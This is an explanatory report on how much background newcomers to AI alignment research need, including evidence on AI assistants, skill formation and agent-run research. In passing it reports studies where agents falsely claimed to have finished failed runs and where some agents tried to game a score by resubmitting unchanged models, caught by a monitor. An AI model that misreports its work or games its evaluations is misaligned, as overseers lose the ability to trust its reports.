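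A first reinforcement-learning project needs more background, and it usually shouldn't be a newcomer's first training project. If prompting or supervised fine-tuning can answer the question, either will be quicker and easier to check. Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines*, for a reinforcement-learning course, follow a similar order. Students first train a small model on pairs of better and worse answers, then use a method that rewards the model's own answers according to a rule, and finally compare both with baselines.

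Beyond the fine-tuning basics, newcomers should be able to calculate an advantage by hand, predict how many groups will be empty at a given success rate, and explain what clipping does. They should also know that the KL penalty discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the original. Value networks, which PPO uses to estimate how good a situation is, can wait if the project uses GRPO, which has none. Most of the material on games and robots can also wait. A good exercise is a small run on arithmetic problems that the model already solves about a third of the time, followed by the same run with random rewards.

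## How much must a newcomer know when an AI assistant writes the code?

A newcomer who wants to train a small model on arithmetic problems, with random rewards as a control, no longer has to write the training loop. An AI assistant, meaning a language model that explains material or writes and runs code, can usually write one in minutes and explain clipping when the newcomer reaches that line. Just-in-time learning therefore takes much less effort, but the assistant also lets the newcomer finish the exercise without learning enough to notice if the loop is wrong.

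The earlier threshold for advance study, $c/(c+d)$, with $c$ the hours of study and $d$ the extra cost of learning late, shows how these two effects pull apart. For a ten-hour topic it was 83 per cent if the gap only crashed the code and 20 per cent if it led to an unnoticed error that wasted a week. Suppose an assistant halves the study time and cuts the cost of a crash from two hours to half an hour, but doesn't help with errors that nobody notices. The thresholds become

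$$\frac{5}{5+0.5}\approx 0.91 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5}{5+40}\approx 0.11.$$

It now makes even less sense to study in advance for crashes, and more sense to study for errors a newcomer wouldn't notice. These numbers are invented too, and an assistant will catch some of those errors, so the real change is probably smaller.

### Using an assistant to learn

Nanda thinks language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, so people new to a field have the most to gain from them. He tells readers to give the model the paper or the library's source code instead of relying on what it remembers, and to get two answers side by side. He suggests asking the model about any missing background, such as the basics of PyTorch. He wrote this advice in September 2025 and expected it to go out of date fast.

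He also has a good test of understanding, in which the newcomer puts a survey of the field in the model's context, describes a technique in their own words, and asks the model for criticism until the description is right. Assistants tend to flatter, so he suggests telling the model that somebody else wrote the description and that it seems wrong. For example, a newcomer might write that activation patching shows where a model stores a fact. A useful critic would reply that patching shows which internal values changed the output for the prompts tested. The pretence could also lead the model to invent faults in a correct description, so it's worth checking its objections against the survey.

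Nanda was struck by how much better his MATS scholars were in one round than those in a round six months earlier, and he credits a good part of this to better language models. He may be right, but the later scholars could also have been stronger applicants, and he had had more practice at supervising. He was also judging their research, which can improve with a better tool even if the scholars understand less of it.

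### What programmers learned with and without an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured understanding separately from output. Their experiment at Anthropic had 52 participants who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio: a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

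Everyone had instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant, GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

Participants with the assistant scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower on average, or 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it, although 4.15 points is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Participants with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, though all of them completed both programs and four of the 26 without it did not.

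The gap was largest on debugging questions. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors themselves. They hadn't planned the breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The debugging gap is still worrying for someone who plans to check an assistant's code, since they would need to know how to debug.

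Scores also varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
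| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second program | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without an assistant. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the habits caused the scores, and each row has only two to seven people, too few to support that claim. Someone who already understood this kind of programming would find it easier to ask good conceptual questions, and would probably have done well anyway. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so retyping probably isn't worth the time.

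The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the programming tasks. They were told to work as fast as possible and were paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn Trio properly. They also weren't beginners. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior".

GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and people now often use agents, which edit and run code themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they leave people with less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of students, supports this. It reports that coding agents let people finish tasks without understanding the code.

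*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar pattern across controlled experiments, where AI help often improves people's immediate work but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The results depend heavily on how the help is set up. The paper also notes that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

One such set-up is an assistant that withholds complete solutions. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary assistant, one that withheld complete solutions, or the second assistant plus a workbench for running and debugging code. The group with the workbench improved most, among both initially weaker and initially stronger learners. The researchers were testing their own system on small groups, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's suggestion that people learn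 from working through errors.

The longer-term evidence is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was replacing practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern didn't appear among users linked to teams at two major programming contests. Those contests may select people who use AI alongside practice, so the result doesn't show that strong programmers can safely let AI replace their practice.

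A low score on Trio matters only to someone who needs to know Trio. An alignment newcomer can let an assistant write all the plotting code and learn nothing about the plotting library. Letting the assistant choose the test data is much riskier, because a newcomer who can't judge that choice can't judge the result either.

### Recognising poor work

The people MATS Research interviewed about hiring thought AI tools were raising the standard they expected from staff. They said senior engineers got more from the tools because they noticed badly designed code and told the model how to fix it, while junior engineers often accepted what it wrote and built tangled programs that somebody later had to rewrite.

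These are impressions, and they mostly concern software that many people will maintain for years. Tangled code matters less in a three-day mini-project that nobody will use again, though it still makes mistakes harder to find. Clean code that runs the wrong experiment is a bigger risk for a newcomer. Suppose someone asks an assistant to find the layer where a truth probe works best and report its accuracy. The assistant might choose the layer by its test score, which would inflate the reported accuracy. A newcomer who knows about validation data can fix this by simply asking the assistant to use it to choose the layer.

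The assistant's own account of its work isn't enough of a check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work as an agent. In three out of four failed runs, the model's last message claimed it had finished the job.

### When agents did all the engineering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested what happens when engineering is no longer an obstacle. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training set. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors. One of each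 original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a fault in the agents' software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

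Much of what went wrong was in core practice. The agents started with reasonable ideas, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them when the results were negative. A small test often misses a real effect. For example, a probe tested on 20 examples of a balanced yes-or-no question needs at least 15 right answers to beat chance at the usual 5 per cent level. A probe with a true accuracy of 65 per cent will reach that score only about a quarter of the time. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

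The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found. But the reviewers listed fatal faults among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. After a poor review, one agent instead ran stronger experiments, including a test of a rival method with the same training budget, which overturned its own main claim. A newcomer could reasonably ask an assistant to list everything wrong with an experiment, but would then have to work out which objections matter most.

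Two research questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent did find a realistic data set. None of this tests a person and an agent working together, so we can't infer from it how well a newcomer would do with such an agent, or whether a stronger researcher would do better.

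### When people had already defined success

Agents did much better on problems where their work could be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time to reduce, such as deception or giving in to users. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

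The researchers had put a lot of judgement into the scoring. For each of three to five benchmarks, they measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{best possible score}-\text{baseline}},$$

and combined the shares by their geometric mean. A method that achieved 60 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would get zero, where an ordinary average would give it 40 per cent. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

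The study also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' best score was also picked from roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would typically score about 5 points above average.

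Some agents tried to exploit that kind of luck. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score. None of the methods the study reported came from a cheating attempt. Still, a newcomer who tells an agent to keep trying until the score goes up should expect some of the improvement to be noise, and should save fresh data for a final test.

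The study covers faults that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues say its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without testing the claim experimentally, that future research programmes of this kind could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident.

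An earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also had a measurable goal, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Its agents outperformed human researchers too. These studies suggest that agents are already good at improving a score that somebody has chosen well. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and did so badly.

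This difference may not last. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that tests of older agents are a poor guide to newer ones. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### What can wait and what can't

None of these studies followed newcomers through an alignment project, so the division below is an inference from the steps of the work and the failures described above.

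| Layer | Easier to postpone | More important for checking results |
|---|---|---|
| Python and PyTorch | Library syntax, plotting, file handling | Reading code, printing shapes, running tests with known answers |
| Mathematics | Most derivations | Sampling error, base rates, the effect of picking the best of many results |
| Core practice | Tuning and tracking software | Data splits, baselines, controls, leakage |
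| Deep learning | Coding backpropagation or an optimiser | Which tokens count in the loss, what a transformer can see, signs of a bad learning rate |
| Specialities | Nearly everything the project doesn't use | Enough about simple methods to ask for them as baselines |

Core practice has grown the most in importance, because an assistant can run a badly planned experiment as quickly as a good one. The newcomer has to ask for the right comparison, or at least notice when it is missing.

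Newcomers should probably still write a few short parts by hand, such as the data split, the scoring function and the simplest baseline. Errors there often go unnoticed, and fixing them is good debugging practice. The assistant can write most of the rest, then check the newcomer's code for mistakes.

Building a transformer from scratch is different because the only point is to learn from it. The newcomer who accidentally overwrote $x$ in their GPT-2 learned why the original vector has to pass through each block. An assistant would probably have written that line correctly, and the newcomer might never have thought about it.

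## How can a newcomer decide when to stop studying and start a project?

A newcomer can stop studying once every topic left on the list would take less time, on average, to learn during the project than before it. This means judging one topic at a time. With one extra term, the earlier threshold for advance study can do that. A topic is worth studying now if

$$c < p(c' + d).$$

The new term, $c'$, is the number of hours the topic would take to learn later. As before, $c$ is the number of hours it would take now, $p$ is the chance that the project needs it, and $d$ is the expected loss, in hours, from delay or an unnoticed error. The rule is this report's own illustration and isn't based on data, and the numbers below are invented.

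A newcomer planning a project on a language model might wonder whether to study convolutional networks first. Learning them would take 15 hours, there is a 10 per cent chance of needing them, and interrupting the project to learn them would add about two hours. Learning them only if needed would take 0.1 × (15 + 2) = 1.7 hours on average, far less than 15, so the topic can wait.

Data splits and leakage take three hours to learn, and the project will almost certainly need them, say with a probability of 0.9. If not knowing about leakage brings an even chance of wasting a 40-hour week, the expected loss $d$ is 20 hours. Waiting then takes an expected 0.9 × (3 + 20) = 20.7 hours, compared with three hours for studying now, so the newcomer should study them before starting the project.

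Neither answer depends on precise guesses. Convolutional networks are worth studying first only if $p$ is above 88 per cent, while data splits are worth studying first if $p$ is above 13 per cent. The answer for coding a transformer depends more on the guess. If it takes 12 hours now or ten later, and $d$ is eight, the break-even point is 67 per cent. A novice who guesses 50 per cent should wait and one who guesses 80 should study, but novices have little basis for either guess.

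Novices will find $d$ even harder to estimate, because people who have never seen a leak don't expect one. If they set $d$ to zero and assume the topic takes equally long to learn later, the right-hand side is $pc$, which can never exceed $c$, so they would study nothing if they followed the rule.

A mentor who knows the project can often estimate $p$ in a few minutes. Without one, a newcomer can count how many of ten similar papers use the topic in their methods sections. A checklist written by someone experienced helps estimate $d$, since it lists mistakes that have wasted other people's time. Replicating a published result reduces $d$ itself, because the newcomer notices a wrong number within hours instead of never. Even if replication cut $d$ for leakage from 20 hours to four, waiting to learn the topic would still take 6.3 hours on average, compared with three hours to learn it now.

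### Tests that take a day or less

People also misjudge their own knowledge, and the four tests below can show them what they already know. Each takes one to four hours. Those lengths are loosely based on tests that employers and training programmes use, but nobody has checked whether these four tests predict success in a first alignment project.

One exercise is to train a small classifier in three hours, starting from an empty file. The newcomer divides a data set of handwritten digits into training, validation and test sets, chooses the settings on the validation set, and uses the test set once. Then they shuffle the training labels and train again. With ten equally common digits and 1,000 test images, accuracy should fall to about 10 per cent, give or take two points. If it stays well above that, information about the test answers is reaching the model. As a rough guide to timing, a junior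 test in SkillPanel's *PyTorch online coding tests & interview questions* allows 63 minutes for answering multiple-choice questions and completing an unfinished training pipeline.

**The newcomer codes a small transformer with help (four hours).** They may use documentation and an AI assistant, but they have to predict how the model should behave. If it predicts one character at a time from a set of 65, its loss before training should be near $\ln 65 \approx 4.17$. Changing the last character of the input should not change the output at any earlier position. If it does, the model has access to the characters it is supposed to predict, and its training loss will be misleadingly low. Someone whose first project is a multiple-choice evaluation can skip this test.

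A one-hour test of readiness is to explain a result's baseline. Suppose a detector of deceptive transcripts correctly classifies 86 per cent of 500 transcripts, 400 of which are honest. To pass, the newcomer should notice that always answering "honest" scores 80 per cent, and suggest another simple rule to try, such as flagging the longest transcripts. They can then repeat the exercise with a real paper, writing down the baselines they would want before checking which ones the paper includes.

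**Find planted bugs (90 minutes).** A friend or an assistant adds three bugs to a working training script, none of which makes it crash. For example, they might delete the line that resets the gradients, so that PyTorch adds them up from step to step. The newcomer looks for the bugs without help. OpenAI's interviews for research roles include a round on debugging machine-learning code, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025).

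MATS uses tests of similar length. In its latest round, it told applicants to the empirical track to allow three to five hours for a coding assessment. An applicant to the previous round describes two tests of about an hour and a half each in *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*. The coding test was mostly about writing good evaluations of language-model outputs. In the research-taste test, applicants had to suggest hypotheses about an invented scenario and a sensible order for investigating them.

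A failed test shows which topic to study. Someone whose classifier fails the shuffled-label check should spend up to ten hours on data splits and try again. After a second failure, starting a replication or finding a mentor would probably help more than a full course.

Passing a coding test is limited evidence that a newcomer is ready for a project. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of selection data, reports that applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in. When an admitted applicant was paired with a rejected one, the admitted applicant had the higher score in 70 to 78 per cent of pairs. But among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* checked for this pattern in three separate cohorts.

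Coding may still matter, since MATS had presumably turned away most of the weak programmers. The rest of the application didn't predict much either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the features together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The lowest figure came from only 57 people, and in a sample that small, five columns of random numbers would explain about 9 per cent on average. If an organisation with interviews, references and test scores can't predict research performance well, a newcomer shouldn't spend months trying to prove to themselves that they are ready.

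### Plans for three people

These plans assume ten hours a week. The hours are guesses based on what each project requires, and readers should replace them with their own.

| Person | Study first | Tests | First project | Reassess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, no machine learning | 16 hours | 4 hours | Evaluation, 40 hours | End of week 6 |
| Physics PhD, little software experience | 60 hours | 8 hours | Interpretability replication, 32 hours | End of week 10 |
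| Student with two machine-learning courses | 10 hours | 10 hours, before studying | Fine-tuning with a control, 40 hours | End of week 6 |

The software engineer already has the skills that take longest to learn, so she should choose a project that uses them. She could take 100 small programming tasks and, in half of them, change one test so that no program can pass. She would count how often a model reports success on the impossible tasks, and how often it wrongly reports failure on the others. She can check each report automatically by running the tests.

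She needs about five hours on baselines and controls, six on sampling error and paired comparisons, and five on how chat models format text and how sampling settings affect their output. Learning backpropagation now would take her ten hours, and she has a 5 per cent chance of needing it. If she waits and does turn out to need it, she will spend those ten hours plus a two-hour delay, so the expected time from waiting is 0.05 × (10 + 2) = 0.6 hours. She can take the classifier and baseline tests and leave out the transformer.

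The physicist has nearly the opposite profile. He is fluent in linear algebra and probability but has only written short scripts for his own use. About 45 of his 60 hours should go to Python and PyTorch, including functions, automated tests, version control and tensor shapes. Another ten should go to the transformer, and five to held-out data and leakage. A physicist can easily underrate that last topic, because someone who usually fits three parameters to thousands of measurements may never have needed a held-out set.

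The newcomer then rebuilds a truth probe on a small model and compares his accuracy with the published figure. Six weeks is a long time to wait before working with a language model, so he should run somebody else's working probe in week 2 and change one thing at a time. By week 7 he will know which parts of PyTorch he uses.

The student should start with the four tests, which take about ten hours in total, because after two courses she could be fluent or barely remember the lectures. She should then spend another ten hours studying whatever she failed, plus chat templates, LoRA and which tokens count towards the loss. Her project is to fine-tune a small model on bad financial advice, with a matched control.

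She can put off a third course, perhaps 120 hours on reinforcement learning, because her project involves no rewards. Even with a 5 per cent chance that she will need the whole course later, the expected study time is about six hours. If a course is only partly relevant, she can apply the rule to each topic. If only eight hours of the course pass, she can study those and skip the rest.

All three should keep a log during the project of every topic that interrupted them and how many hours each took. At the reassessment, they can replace some guesses about $d$ with real figures. The log can't include errors they never noticed, so someone else should also read the code or the write-up. They should hold the reassessment on the planned date even if the project is unfinished. If the same gap has delayed them by a week or more, they should spend the next few weeks studying that topic. If they disliked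 the work itself, they could try a project in another area before studying more for this one.

### When the goal is an independent project

Working alone raises $d$ for everything to do with checking results. The engineer and the student should each add about ten hours to reproduce one published number with the code they plan to use. The physicist's project is already a replication, so he needs no extra time until he moves on to an original question.

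They can also get free outside help from ARENA's Slack group for people working through its material on their own. A specific question in the group, such as "what baseline would you want to see for this?", is more likely to get a useful answer than a general request for feedback.

An independent project has no deadline, so it is easy to keep postponing. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda asked 2025 applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send a write-up with a summary of what they had learned. This is a good example of how to limit a project, and anyone who can run a small model can set themselves the same task.

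### When the goal is a research fellowship

Fellowships accept people who know little machine learning more often than many newcomers assume. MATS says that earlier experience is helpful but not required, and that many of its successful fellows come from fields such as mathematics and physics. Anthropic requires candidates for its four-month safety fellowship to be fluent in Python, but lists machine-learning research experience only as something strong candidates may have. The physicist should therefore add about 40 hours of programming before applying to Anthropic.

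The applicant to MATS had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, but got a place working with OpenAI's safety team. They applied to nine research streams, and eight turned them down. They also had a degree in mathematics and computer science, several research papers and a software internship, so their case doesn't show that a beginner can get in without preparation.

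Research close to a mentor's area can count for more than another course. For its summer 2026 round, as MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* sets out, the programme gave empirical applicants a score of

$$0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,$$

where $R$ stands for research skills, $T$ for technical skills and $S$ for soft skills. Machine-learning engineering made up half of $T$, or 17.5 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied $R$ by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

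Suppose the physicist scores 4 for research, all for physics work counted as distant. If a project changed that rating to "adjacent", his total would rise by 0.50 × 4 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.5. Assuming every part uses the same scale, he would need almost three more points in machine-learning engineering to gain as much. One small replication might not persuade the graders, and later rounds may use different weights, but under this formula a relevant project helps him more than further general study.

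Different types of project also call for different skills. MATS found that interpretability streams gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams valued software engineering and soft skills. The physicist's choice of project fits this finding, and the engineer might do well to make her second project about control.

The successful applicant spent 35 to 40 hours applying, more than half of them on written answers for the streams, and thinks 24 hours would be enough for most similar people. The second stage allowed only about a week, which is too short to learn a subject or finish a first project. All three should plan for 25 to 40 hours of applications and another ten to turn the project into a public write-up, which MATS recommends as a way to build a track record and find references.

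They should also practise writing without an AI assistant. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* prohibits applicants from using language models for any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly allows it. The coding test in the earlier round did include an AI helper, but the applicant found it more frustrating than useful.

Even a good application will probably fail. Of the 2,203 people who applied for the summer 2026 fellowship, 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. The project should therefore be worth doing without the fellowship, and rejected applicants shouldn't automatically go back to studying. The selection process is also noisy. Some streams used a research-taste test, and according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 53 per cent of the applicants who exceeded expectations on it were not ranked by any stream, while 12 per cent of those who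 fell below expectations were ranked.

### When the goal is an engineering job at a large lab

The three plans differ most here because large labs have different kinds of engineering jobs. The engineer should apply now, since Harvard FAS Career Services says OpenAI is unlikely to ask traditional, backend or systems engineers more than a few high-level questions about machine learning. She might spend 10 to 20 hours on an overview and the topics the recruiter names, and continue her evaluation project while she waits.

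For research roles, the same guide describes a general coding interview on topics that candidates need to learn very well beforehand. It also describes the debugging round and an interview on common machine-learning topics, for which NumPy (a library for numerical arrays) and PyTorch are helpful. The guide is second-hand and dates from April 2025, so a candidate should ask the recruiter what the current rounds cover. The answer greatly changes $p$. Debugging PyTorch without help might have a 30 per cent chance of mattering in the student's first project, but it is nearly certain to matter in an interview that tests it.

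After her first project, the student could spend 100 to 200 hours rebuilding and debugging training code. If she plans to replicate a paper and expects it to take more than 100 hours, 80,000 Hours advises first getting feedback on her choice of paper, possibly from the lab where she wants to work.

The physicist is furthest from this kind of job. He probably needs several hundred hours of software engineering, and he would learn much of it faster by working on a shared codebase with experienced programmers. A fellowship or research-assistant post is a more realistic next step for him, and his ten-week plan doesn't need to change.
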